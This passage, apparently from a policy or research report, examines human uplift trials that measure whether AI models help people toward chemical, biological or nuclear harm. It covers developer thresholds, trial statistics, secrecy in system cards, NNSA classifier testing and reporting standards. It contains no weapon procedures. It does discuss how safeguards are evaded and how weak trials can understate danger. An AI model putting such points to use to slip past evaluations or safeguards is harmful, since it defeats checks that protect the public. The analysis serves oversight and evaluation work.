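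Google DeepMind set a comparable level in the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. A model reaches this level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Developers can follow the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists CBRN attacks among the risks they must assess, including the risk that a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors. It mentions human uplift studies as one suitable method, but leaves developers to define their own risk levels.

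| Threshold | Who the model helps | Compared with | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Not stated | "Significantly" |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Replaces one of perhaps hundreds of leading specialists |
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" |
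| OpenAI, Critical | Experts (or nobody, if the model works alone) | Not stated | Makes a highly dangerous novel threat possible |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Not stated | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| EU Code of Practice | Malicious actors | Not stated | "Significantly" |

None of these thresholds includes a number, and only two specify a baseline. Under CB-1, a developer could justify comparing a new model with either the internet alone or last year's AI. Comparing it with last year's AI would usually make the uplift look much smaller. OpenAI's High level has a fixed 2021 baseline, which suggests a comparison with the internet alone.

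Existing trials also suit some thresholds much better than others. Most participants in the Active Site trial were undergraduates, so its results are directly relevant to CB-1 and High but of little use for assessing CB-2 or Critical. A direct test of CB-2 would give some well-funded teams the model and others a world-leading weapons specialist, then check whether the teams with the model did as well. Few such specialists exist, and no responsible organisation would run the experiment with a real weapon, so Anthropic has to use indirect tests to infer whether the model would match a specialist.

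Anthropic (2026) revised the wording of CB-2 in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier wording focused on helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic called the change a clarification. It looks more substantial than that, because a model that enabled such a team to do three years' work in one, but didn't replace the leading specialist the team needed, could have met the earlier description without meeting the new one.

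The following month, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, though the decision was close. A threshold is less reassuring if the developer revises it shortly before a close decision, even though Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion under the old wording and the new wording may describe the danger better. CB-2 also matters more now because *CB Threat Models* lists Claude Mythos Preview as having probably crossed CB-1.

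### Anthropic's numerical threshold

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 gives numerical thresholds for a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Based on its threat models, Anthropic treated a ratio of 5 or more between the average scores of the group with Opus 4 and the control group as a significant additional risk, and a ratio of 2.8 or less as keeping the risk acceptable. The group with Opus 4 averaged 63% of the available points and the control group averaged 25%, a ratio of about 2.5.

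The model could not have reached the upper figure, because a control score of 25% limits the ratio to 4. It could have reached the lower figure, since an average score of 70% with Opus 4 would have produced a ratio of 2.8.

The result could easily have exceeded the lower figure by chance as well. If the control group had averaged 22.5%, the ratio would have been 2.8. In groups of eight to ten people, one control participant scoring 20 to 25 points lower would have been enough to produce that average.

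Anthropic didn't treat the result of 2.5 as a pass, and released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards. That was reasonable given how few people took part, but it means that Anthropic relied on its own judgement rather than the threshold. A developer could rely more on a numerical threshold if it first ran a small pilot to see how well people do without AI, then chose a measure that the model could fail, such as the share of plans without critical errors.

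### From uplift to harm

Whether a ratio of 2.8 is acceptable depends on how much harm it would lead to. In the simplest calculation,

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that each succeeds × harm per success

Suppose 100 people or groups a year try to start an epidemic, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, and each success would kill 100,000 people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year. If AI multiplies the chance of success by 2.8, it adds 1,800 expected deaths a year, and if it multiplies the chance by 5, it adds 4,000. But if the original chance was 1 in 1,000, the same ratios add 18,000 and 40,000. A developer can't tell whether a ratio is tolerable without an estimate of how often attacks would succeed without AI, and nobody knows that figure.

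An uplift study provides evidence about only the middle term of the formula, and usually for only part of an attack. AI that doubles the quality of written plans won't double the number of successful attacks if most attackers fail later in the laboratory. AI could also change the other terms by leading more people to attempt an attack or an attacker to choose a deadlier agent. Safeguards reduce uplift, because someone the model refuses to help gains less than a study volunteer using an unrestricted version.

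### What forecasters expect from a fivefold uplift

In a Forecasting Research Institute survey on how uplift affects the risk of harm, Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the results of the Active Site trial and estimate the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The outbreak could come from an attack or a laboratory accident, and had to kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. The forecasters then estimated the risk again for several possible results of a hypothetical 2026 repeat of the trial with newer models.

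| Assumed success rate in the AI group | Median probability of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

In the second row, 5% of the control group still succeeds, so AI has increased success fivefold, while the forecast risk of an outbreak slightly more than doubles. That increase of 0.4 percentage points means 400 additional expected deaths that year if an outbreak would kill 100,000 people, and 40,000 if it would kill ten million.

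One simple explanation fits all three medians. Suppose a third of the 0.3% comes from people like the trial's novices and rises in proportion to their success, while the rest comes from accidents, experts and states and doesn't change. A fivefold uplift would then give 0.2% + 5 × 0.1% = 0.7%, and a tenfold uplift would give 1.2%, close to the forecast of 1.3%. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but their answers imply an assumption of this kind. A forecaster who thought novices accounted for nearly all the risk, or almost none of it, would give quite different numbers.

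The estimates depend on judgements about things the trial didn't measure, such as how many people would attempt an attack. Most of the forecasters thought success at the trial's tasks would correlate with the ability to construct an influenza virus. They expected a weaker correlation with outbreaks, which is sensible because an attacker who has made a virus still has to use it.

Experience can't settle the question either, because a risk of 0.3% a year means one such outbreak about every 330 years and 0.7% means one about every 140 years. Whatever happens in 2028 will barely help to tell the two apart. The forecasters also disagreed widely, with the middle half of their estimates in the first survey ranging from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The range narrowed after they saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts, perhaps because they had learned something or didn't want to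 stand out. They also considered several imagined results together, which may have made them feel they should forecast a higher risk for a higher success rate.

They reacted less to the real result, although the AI group had done far worse than most of them expected. Of the 65 who answered again after learning this, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A developer could use these forecasts to check whether its own assumptions about risk differ greatly from those of informed people, but the forecasts are too uncertain to justify a cut-off as exact as 2.8.

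### Trials take months and releases take weeks

Even a developer with a perfect threshold would struggle to finish a large trial before releasing a model. According to METR, companies typically have days or a few weeks between the end of training and release. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, and the results appeared about six months after the last session. Four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of the trial itself.

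Some decisions come before release. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches Critical. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, covers separate protections for research, internal use and public release. A trial that starts when training ends would be too late to inform the protections for research, and perhaps those for internal use.

Luca Righetti, who worked on the Active Site trial, proposes a way round this in METR's February 2026 post. Developers would go on using fast benchmarks for each new model, while a separate team ran a large trial about every six months to check what the benchmark scores mean for real users. Suppose a model that scores 60% on a benchmark gives an uplift of 5 percentage points in one trial, and a model that scores 80% gives 12 points in the next. A developer about to release a model that scores 70% could then estimate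 its uplift at roughly 8.5 points without waiting for another trial. Righetti suggests that if decision-makers needed evidence constantly, researchers could keep one trial running and recruit new participants as models came out.

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, so two a year would cost $3.8 million. Developers could split this, or government AI institutes could run the trials. Righetti considers a shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can organise such a study, a bigger obstacle than money. He also points out that most of the costs are fixed, so it is easy to let participants use an additional model. That is true if researchers only want the combined effect of several models, but measuring each model's effect would require a separate group of participants for each.

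Righetti's proposal applies only if the developer can meaningfully reverse a release. If a trial finds a problem with a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can tighten its safeguards, and a few months of somewhat higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. He accepts that this reasoning fails for releases nobody can undo, such as publishing a model's weights. It also fails if the possible harm between trials is too great or the next trial is too far away.

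### Objections to periodic trials

Tightening safeguards doesn't undo the help people have already received. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* describes a scientist who used Claude in May 2026 to prepare a grant application for work on chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes. The scientist wanted to create mutations that would help the virus spread more easily and escape the immune system, and Anthropic found signs that the work was for a military research body. Anthropic banned the accounts linked to such cases, but the users keep what they had already learned. The company admitted that it could not always tell weapons research from legitimate medical research.

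The same case gives some support to Righetti's condition, because it shows that a company can change its rules after release. Anthropic had kept lighter biology safeguards on older models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, because it judged that these models could not meaningfully help a skilled user with dangerous research. It later restricted a wider range of requests as its models improved.

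Safeguards also have to be switched on. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that for 11 months Anthropic's biological classifiers did not cover exchanges with contractors. Contractors are easier to identify than the general public, so the gap may have done no harm. But a plan to release a model first and tighten its safeguards later depends on the company knowing where those safeguards apply.

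A second objection is that two trials a year may be too few, and too imprecise, to show what a benchmark score means. The Active Site trial could only place the difference between the groups within a range of almost 17 percentage points, so a rise from 5 to 12 points between two trials of that size could easily be due to chance. The relationship between scores and uplift might also change as models gain abilities that a written benchmark doesn't test, such as better image recognition. Once two models both score 98%, the benchmark can't show which one would help a novice more.

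Periodic trials with novices would also leave CB-2 and Critical largely untested. Righetti wants to see studies with experts piloted. Until those studies produce results, developers will have little direct evidence of how much their most capable models help experts when they decide whether to release them.

Righetti recommends that developers decide in advance which trial results would require safeguards, and have those safeguards ready before they see the results. Classifiers for CBRN requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that started only after an alarming result would have to delay its release or release the model without adequate protection. Using safeguards early also gives developers time to reduce the number of legitimate scientific questions their models refuse.

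Anthropic and OpenAI have acted before the evidence was conclusive. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Opus 4 in May 2025, a month before the Active Site trial began. OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold in biology and was preparing for this. In July 2025, it treated ChatGPT agent as having reached that threshold, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI held back some work on the model.

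Developers who add safeguards as a precaution can still use a later trial to find out whether those safeguards are worth the burden they place on legitimate researchers. But a null result would be a weak reason to remove them unless the trial was large enough to rule out uplift of the size that worried the developers.

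## What secrecy about chemical, biological and nuclear risk hides

Outsiders who want to check a developer's decision about a dangerous model need to know what its uplift study did and found. For chemical, biological and nuclear risks, they often can't find out, because some details could help an attacker, some are state secrets, and some the developer would rather not share.

The reason for an omission is often unclear. In the public version of its May 2025 report on stricter safeguards, Anthropic says it left out proprietary information, details that attackers could use, and preliminary analyses. Vaccaro and colleagues list one uplift trial from that report, in which 24 people in groups of eight did a task about acquiring an infectious virus. According to their table, the report gives no scores, only a statement that the result wasn't significant. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic left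 the scores out to protect the public, to protect its business, or because it didn't think them worth including.

The reason matters because some omissions are much easier to justify than others.

| What stays secret | How publishing it could help an attacker | What outsiders can't check without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Suggests a workable route | Whether the task resembles a real attack |
| Scoring guides | Lists the correct steps | Whether the points went to the steps that matter |
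| Transcripts | Show how to get useful answers | What the AI contributed, and what it refused to do |
| Failure points | Show which problem to solve first | Whether a better model would remove the obstacle |
| Sample and effect sizes | Very little, unless broken down by route | How large the uplift is, and how uncertain |

### Details that could help an attacker

The scoring guide is usually the most dangerous document in a planning study. To mark a plan for a biological attack, graders need a list of steps that would work, so anyone who obtained the guide would have a better plan than most participants wrote. But if the guide is kept secret, outsiders can't tell whether the scores mean anything. For example, a guide might award the same points for listing protective gloves as for solving the problem that defeats most attempts, so an AI that helped only with the gloves would appear to give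 real uplift.

Transcripts are dangerous because they may record which questions got past a model's safeguards and which answers were correct. They can also change how a result is interpreted, as the chats and notebooks from the Active Site trial did for the DNA task.

Published effect sizes are dangerous only if they are detailed enough to help an attacker choose a route. The attacker in the earlier example has four possible routes, each with a 1% chance of success, and AI raises the chance on one of them to 10%. If he picks a route at random and uses AI, he succeeds 3.25% of the time. If researchers publish the uplift for each route, he can pick the best one and raise his chance to 10%. The average uplift alone gives him almost no information he can use.

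Publishing the number of participants, their education and the time they had would also do little to help an attacker. An attacker might learn from an overall result which model to try, but he could also find that out by trying several. The risk of helping attackers is therefore a good reason to withhold a scoring guide, but not to withhold details such as the sample size.

### What developers leave out of system cards

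Companies have other reasons not to publish a full account of a trial. It might reveal what an unreleased model can do, how its safeguards work, or that the developer knew of a problem before release. When Paskov and colleagues looked for specialists to interview about uplift studies, only one person from an AI company took part, despite several attempts to reach others. They think this was likely due to companies' limits on disclosure rather than a lack of interest in the method.

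One of their interviewees complained about trying to work out from model cards (another name for system cards) what a study had involved: "Did they have a day to do the task? A week?" The interviewee couldn't even tell whether participants had taken a multiple-choice exam or done an intensive planning exercise. These details can change how worrying a result is. The 15-point gap in the bicycle trial, for example, might vanish if everyone had a week to fix the gears. On a harder task, a week might instead widen the gap by giving people time to learn to use the chatbot well.

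Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed nine public evaluations of whether AI helps people with harmful tasks. The table shows what they found for six of them.

| Model and task | Number of people | Ratio of scores with and without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, planning to acquire a bioweapon | Not given | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4, planning to acquire a bioweapon | Not given | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reconstructing a virus | Not given | 1.97 |
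| GPT-4, biological threat tasks | 100 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3, planning a chemical or biological attack | Not given | Not given |
| Llama 3, a cybersecurity challenge | 62 | Not given |

The entry for Opus 4 may be slightly harsh, because the Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers gives a range of eight to ten people per group for Anthropic's trials. But readers have to look outside the table's sources to find that range, which should appear beside the result. Four of the nine evaluations were reported without a sample size, and four without an effect size. Only OpenAI's GPT-4 study had data that others could examine.

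All four evaluations that gave no effect size reported no significant difference. Readers most need the numbers for results like these, because a small trial can miss a large effect. The trial in Anthropic's safeguards report had only eight people in each group. A developer could truthfully report no significant uplift from a trial that small even if the model had helped people a great deal.

Secrecy can make AI look more dangerous than it is, as well as less, when developers give figures only for significant results. Suppose a model improves people's scores by half a standard deviation, and developers keep testing it with nine people per group. A result will be significant only when the measured gain is about one standard deviation or more. Every figure they publish will therefore be at least about twice the true effect, and they will report the more accurate trials only as "not significant".

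Meta reported that its Llama 3 trials found no significant uplift. For Llama 4, it said that it had assessed whether the model could help malicious actors with chemical and biological weapons, but gave no results. Its description is too brief to show whether this was an uplift trial with novices, as some accounts say, or a test of the model alone. Outsiders have more reason to want the details for Llama than for a model whose developer can still tighten its safeguards, because Llama's weights are available to download.

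Other developers have published more. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave both groups' average scores and the number of critical failures per plan, so readers don't have to rely on the ratio alone. Publishing these figures doesn't appear to have helped attackers, so safety is a weak reason for leaving them out of other system cards.

### Studies that never appear

Some studies aren't mentioned even in a system card. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, nine were public and four were under review. The researchers didn't expect to publish the other three because of security or commercial concerns.

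Across the whole field, the share of studies that go unpublished is probably higher than three in 16. People who can't publish their work are also less likely to agree to an interview about it, and 37 of the 53 specialists whom Paskov and colleagues contacted didn't take part. The share may be higher still for misuse. Seven of the 16 studies dealt with worst-case misuse, which makes them the most relevant to catastrophic risk. If all three unpublished studies were in that group, outsiders would never see three of the seven. Paskov and colleagues don't say which three studies were unpublished.

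When studies go unpublished, readers can't tell whether the published ones are typical. The published studies overstate the danger if the missing ones found no uplift, and understate it if developers held back alarming results. Other researchers also can't learn from mistakes in the unpublished studies, such as setting a task too hard for anyone to complete.

### Nuclear weapons and classified testing

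Much of the science relevant to biological weapons is in open journals, so a private group such as Active Site can run a trial on related skills and publish it. In the US, by contrast, the Atomic Energy Act makes information about how to design and manufacture nuclear weapons secret from the moment it exists, even if somebody outside government works it out. Lawyers call this information "born secret".

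An ordinary uplift study would be very awkward to run under that rule. A volunteer who designed a workable weapon might have created secret information, with or without a chatbot's help, and a grader might reveal secret information by telling the developer which designs were correct. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* recalls that John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, showed in 1976 how easily someone could design a nuclear weapon on paper from public information alone. The article also asks whether an AI model could itself be born secret, and suggests that only its outputs might be secret if the developer can prevent it from communicating nuclear secrets, which is extremely difficult with an open-weight model.

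Gupta and colleagues avoided most of these problems by having participants plan how to smuggle nuclear material rather than how to produce it. That let them publish a nuclear result, but it doesn't show whether AI would help someone design a weapon.

To test that, developers need the government, which in the United States means the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the agency had been red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet since April of that year. A pilot programme that ran until February 2025 then let the agency test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. It did not disclose the pilot's findings, citing the sensitivity of the work,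 but planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

The public did learn about a safeguard that came out of the work. According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, NNSA staff tested Claude models for a year and then gave the company a list of warning signs that help distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency prepared the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff see it, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier. In August 2025, Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that the company had begun using the classifier on a limited share of conversations.

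NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so neither could show the other real examples. They tested the classifier on invented prompts instead, and NNSA checked the labels. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts, raised no false alarms, and classified 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

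Those three figures are enough to work out something Anthropic's account doesn't state. Every error was a missed dangerous prompt, so

share of prompts that were dangerous = (1 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.948) ≈ 73%

If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Even with no false alarms among those 80, the true rate could be up to about 4%, which could mean many false alarms in real use, where there are far more harmless conversations. Anthropic reports that the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about events in the Middle East, and that a second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

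This shows how publishing a few numbers can let outsiders check a claim without learning anything dangerous. But the numbers describe a filter and don't show whether Claude could have helped anyone build a weapon. Even if the results of NNSA's tests were public, they probably wouldn't measure uplift, because both organisations describe the tests as red-teaming, which usually has no control group.

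Because the findings are secret, critics can't settle whether the classifier addresses a real danger. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to block. Her conclusion doesn't quite follow, because Phillips had no access to secrets either, and a model might help by finding and combining public information. Khlaaf could still be right that Claude adds little to what people can already do, but the people best placed to judge can't discuss what they found.

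Testing models on classified material may become easier. NNSA (2026) announced in June that it had set up a cloud service with Amazon Web Services for secret nuclear weapons data. A spokesperson told FedScoop that the service was the first to receive agency-wide authorisation for this type of data (*NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*). Its stated purpose is to support a government programme on AI for science. If the agency also used it for uplift studies, it could run more realistic tests, but the results would be no easier to publish.

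### How much a secret result is worth

The best argument for secrecy is that a government can release a secret result later but can't take back a dangerous detail once it is published. Secrecy can also make a study better, because researchers who know their tasks and transcripts will stay secret can test people on something much closer to a real attack than they could if they planned to publish.

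The organisation reporting a secret result usually has something to gain from it. A developer that wants to release a model has many ways to find little uplift without lying, such as recruiting few people, allowing them little time, or choosing a task on which AI is weak. Readers who can't rule these out should give the result less weight.

Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. The developer announces that its trial found no worrying uplift, but nobody can inspect the trial. If the developer would announce this 90% of the time for a safe model and 60% of the time for a dangerous one, the chance that the model is dangerous is now

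(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 14%

Now suppose outsiders can confirm that the trial was large and realistic, and that a trial like this would clear 95% of safe models but only 20% of dangerous ones. After the same announcement, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 5%. The secret result also lowered that chance, but by less than half as much.

The problem also applies to warnings. A company might exaggerate the danger of its model to make it sound powerful, or to encourage rules that would burden competitors. An official is therefore no better off accepting an alarming secret result without question than a reassuring one.

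For most decisions about releasing a model, officials and the public need to know who took part in the study, what the control group could use, how long people had, whether the model's safeguards were on, and how large and uncertain the effect was. They don't need the details that make publication dangerous. Deciding what to publish is harder when the validity of the result depends on the scoring guide or the task itself, since nobody can judge those from a summary.

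### Boards that review publication

Active Site dealt with this by asking an advisory board to review its study before publication. Hong and colleagues report that the board included experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, who advised on the design, weighed the risks of publishing, and authorised the release. The success criteria for each task, the preregistration, the statistical analysis plan and the analysis code are now public.

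The team also made it possible to check the random assignment without seeing anything sensitive. An independent statistician made the assignments at times the team had registered beforehand, using a public computer program and random numbers published by the US standards agency. It would have been very hard for researchers to put the most capable people in the AI group without being noticed. A laboratory running a secret trial could use the same method.

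Two of the study's funders each had one representative on the ten-person board. One of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for AI developers, so an organisation representing the companies whose models were tested had a say in whether the results were published. Hong and colleagues say that the funders had no authority over the design or conduct of the study. They don't explain how the board decided on publication, or whether it asked for anything to be removed. The null result may also have made the decision easier, and approving a result that the funders would dislike would have been clearer evidence of the board's independence.

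### Harmless substitutes

The board had less to worry about because Active Site had chosen harmless tasks. The human cells had tested negative for human pathogens, the bacteria were a harmless laboratory strain, and the virus couldn't cause disease. Hong and colleagues also made the tasks biologically unconnected, so that completing all of them wouldn't amount to one continuous procedure. This design let them publish a lot, but it meant that participants never had to fit the steps together, set up a laboratory or obtain materials. Someone still has to judge how well success on these tasks predicts success on the real ones.

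Vaccaro and colleagues propose to make that judgement with a formula. Researchers would score each task on 18 features, such as its complexity, the knowledge it requires and how long it takes, and combine the scores into a similarity S between the harmless task and the dangerous one. The probability that the harmless task is a valid substitute would then be

P(valid) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β₀ − β₁S))

The worked example compares making a protocol for a harmless protein with planning to acquire dangerous biological materials. The similarity is 0.78, β₀ is 0.75 and β₁ is 1.59, which gives a probability of 88%.

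The two β values are only illustrations. With these values, even two tasks with a similarity of zero would have a 68% chance of being valid substitutes. This part of the proposal also sets a low standard for "valid", requiring a correlation of only 0.25 between uplift on the two tasks, which would leave about 94% of the variation unexplained.

Vaccaro and colleagues say that researchers would need to estimate the real values from experiments. Those experiments would have to measure uplift on the target tasks as well as on the substitutes, which brings back the original problem. Researchers could instead use pairs of harmless tasks, for example by checking whether uplift at growing one kind of cell predicts uplift at growing another. They would then have to assume that the relationship also holds for tasks nobody can safely test.

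### Cleared reviewers and public summaries

A few trusted people could also be allowed to see everything. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested advisory boards suited to the subject, such as national security specialists for a study of bioterrorism. Their interviewees also thought that the level of detail disclosed should depend on the audience. The public might get the design and main results, other researchers might get more of the method, and reviewers with security clearance might see the tasks and transcripts.

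A reviewer cleared to see the secret material could catch a scoring guide that rewards the wrong steps, a flaw no public summary would reveal. But the public then has to trust the reviewer instead of the developer, which is an improvement only if the reviewer is independent, competent and free to disagree in public. The outside assessment of Mythos 5.1 called for more independent assessments, which suggests that one review was not enough.

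Government secrecy makes independent assessment harder to arrange. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) examines an American executive order that sets up classified testing of AI models' cyber capabilities. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps to set the standards and decides whether a model meets them, and nobody outside checks the result. The federation proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors, because these centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers.

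The proposal concerns cyberattacks, but it could work for nuclear or biological testing too. It would remove one conflict of interest but leave another, because these centres depend for their work on government agencies, including some whose judgement they would be checking. Developers are also asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to selected partners. That is enough time for automated tests and red-teaming, but not for a trial as long as Active Site's, which took eight weeks.

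Reviewers can't help the public much if nobody knows what they reviewed. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies take part in the government's voluntary testing programme. The public can't tell a model that passed a classified test from one that nobody tested.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that national AI safety institutes keep secure registers. Researchers would submit their plans for independent review before collecting any data, and the institutes would later store the results. Authorised auditors could then see whether a team had changed its main outcome or left out a trial with unwelcome results. The registers would be more useful to the public if they also openly listed every study, with its start date and number of participants, because people would then at least know how many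 results were missing. If registration were voluntary, the developers with the most to hide would still not take part.

### Contracts that protect publication

Before starting work, an outside team can also insist on the right to publish. Paskov and colleagues report one interviewee's view that a contract can guarantee this, but caution that researchers who depend on the developer can't always negotiate such terms. A team that needs an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards off, can usually get it only from the company that built it, and that company can choose another team if this one asks for too much.

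Funders could strengthen researchers' position by refusing to fund studies without publication rights, and governments could allow developers to release a model only if they give independent teams access. A sensible contract would still let the developer ask for dangerous details to be cut, but would have someone else decide which details are dangerous. No contract can release information that the law keeps secret, so a team studying nuclear weapons would also need the government's permission.

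## Why studies are hard to compare, and the standards proposed

Studies of AI uplift are hard to compare because researchers choose different participants, tasks and measures of success, and the organisations that rely on the results don't agree on what uplift means. If every developer published full details of its trials, outsiders could check each one but would still struggle to compare them.

### What organisations mean by uplift

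*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* reports that leading organisations use "uplift" in contradictory ways. By its account, RAND used the term in a 2025 paper for any increase in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) uses it for help to people who want to cause harm, and OpenAI uses it for gains from one model version to the next. The organisations' own documents use the term less consistently than this account suggests.

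In RAND's 2026 interview study, Paskov and colleagues also count studies that find a loss as uplift studies. The AI Safety Institute (2024) defines "human uplift evaluations" as assessments of how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks, compared with existing tools such as internet search. But in the same document it also writes about chatbots uplifting users in general, with harmful uses as one example.

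The institute also reported that LLMs might help novices with a limited number of tasks in a cyberattack. Security experts had reached that conclusion by comparing the models' performance with experts' performance. Nobody had measured how novices did without an LLM, so this wasn't an uplift evaluation by the institute's own definition.

OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) uses "uplift" both for one model's improvement over another and for the help a model gives people. It reports that o1 showed "a meaningful uplift of 18% over GPT-4o" on 350 questions about virology experiments that had gone wrong, a test with no human users. It also reports that experts found no significant uplift from o1, beyond what existing resources offered, in designing new chemical or biological threats. The two statements are compatible, but a reader could easily take the first to mean that o1 made people 18% more dangerous.

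OpenAI had also used the human sense in January 2024, when it described GPT-4 as giving "at most a mild uplift" in its study of experts and students. The guidelines are therefore only partly right about how the company uses the term.

OpenAI lists another test in the o1 card as measuring how well experts answer questions with and without the model. Six biologists had o1 for a week, and all six said it was significantly useful beyond the internet. OpenAI doesn't report how well any of them did without it, so nobody can calculate an uplift from their answers.

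The guidelines avoid the word "uplift" because it implies improvement. They recommend describing each study as a trial that estimates the effect of a named AI system on a named human outcome, in a given population, compared with a stated alternative. This wording is clumsy, but it would have prevented the confusion over o1, because the 18% figure involves no population or human outcome.

### Two biology studies side by side

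Researchers who define uplift the same way can still produce figures that aren't comparable. Two teams each compared novices who had LLMs with novices who had only the internet. Hong and colleagues reported a ratio of 0.79 from their laboratory trial, and Zhang and colleagues reported 4.16 from their computer-based study.

| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates | 10 people without scientific training for six task sets; 47 with technical backgrounds for the other two |
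| Assignment | Random, with each person in one group throughout | Alternating for the 10, random for the 47 |
| Control group | Internet, with AI sites blocked | Internet, with instructions not to use AI |
| AI system | Leading models from three developers, without safety classifiers | Several developers' models, with safeguards |
| Experience with AI | Four hours of training for everyone | Some participants had experience of testing LLMs |
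| Time | Up to 156 hours | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks |
| Outcome | Completing three hands-on tasks | Correct answers and solutions at a computer |
| Measure | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
| Result (95% interval) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) |

The difference in measures is easy to correct. In the laboratory study, 4 of 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with 5 of 76 without it, which gives an odds ratio of 0.78. The computer-based study's odds ratio of 4.16 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 3.5. The gap between the two studies remains large on either measure.

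The differences in tools don't explain the gap either. Zhang and colleagues relied largely on trust to keep their control group off AI, and any cheating would probably have made their uplift look smaller. Their models also had safeguards, which could only have reduced the help people got. If the two studies had used the same safety settings and the same blocks on the control group's access to AI, their results might have been even further apart.

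The type of task probably matters most. To complete the laboratory sequence, a participant had to succeed at three long procedures by hand, while one good piece of advice could be enough to answer a question correctly. In the computer-based study, AI also gave no detectable help with the long virology design problem, but different people answered the written questions, so readers can't tell how much of the difference in uplift came from the task and how much from the people.

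The number of people behind each figure also differs more than you would guess from the totals. Ten people gave all the human answers to the six sets of written questions. More answers from the same ten would make the estimate for them more precise, but would tell us little about how much other novices would gain.

Subtracting one headline number from the other therefore doesn't show how much harder laboratory work is than answering questions. To measure that difference, researchers would need to give the same people both kinds of task, with the same models and control group.

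### What existing reporting rules cover

Medical researchers faced a similar problem and agreed on what every trial report should contain. Their widely used checklist, CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), covers a trial's design, conduct and outcomes. Hong and colleagues followed it in part by including a CONSORT diagram, which shows how many participants were in each group and how many left.

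CONSORT sets standards for reporting, so a badly designed trial can comply with it. A team could test nine people per group on a trivial task and still comply by describing everything accurately, though readers could at least see how weak the evidence was.

CONSORT-AI adds 14 reporting items for medical trials of AI, including the version of the algorithm and how people interact with it. A companion standard, SPIRIT-AI, covers the plan researchers write before such a trial. Both were designed for medical products that stay the same during a study. They don't deal adequately with a chatbot that the developer updates every few weeks, or with control participants who can open a rival product on their phones.

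STREAM, a reporting standard from 2025, covers tests of AI models, starting with chemical and biological threats, but explicitly excludes randomised trials with human participants. A developer could follow STREAM when reporting a virology benchmark, then describe its uplift trial in the same system card without giving the number of participants.

### The five principles and 33 guidelines

The 2026 guidelines are an attempt to fill this gap. They are based on five principles, four from a framework that social scientists have used for decades and the fifth from guidelines on open science. The last column of the table shows how the bicycle trial could violate each principle.

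| Principle | Question | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
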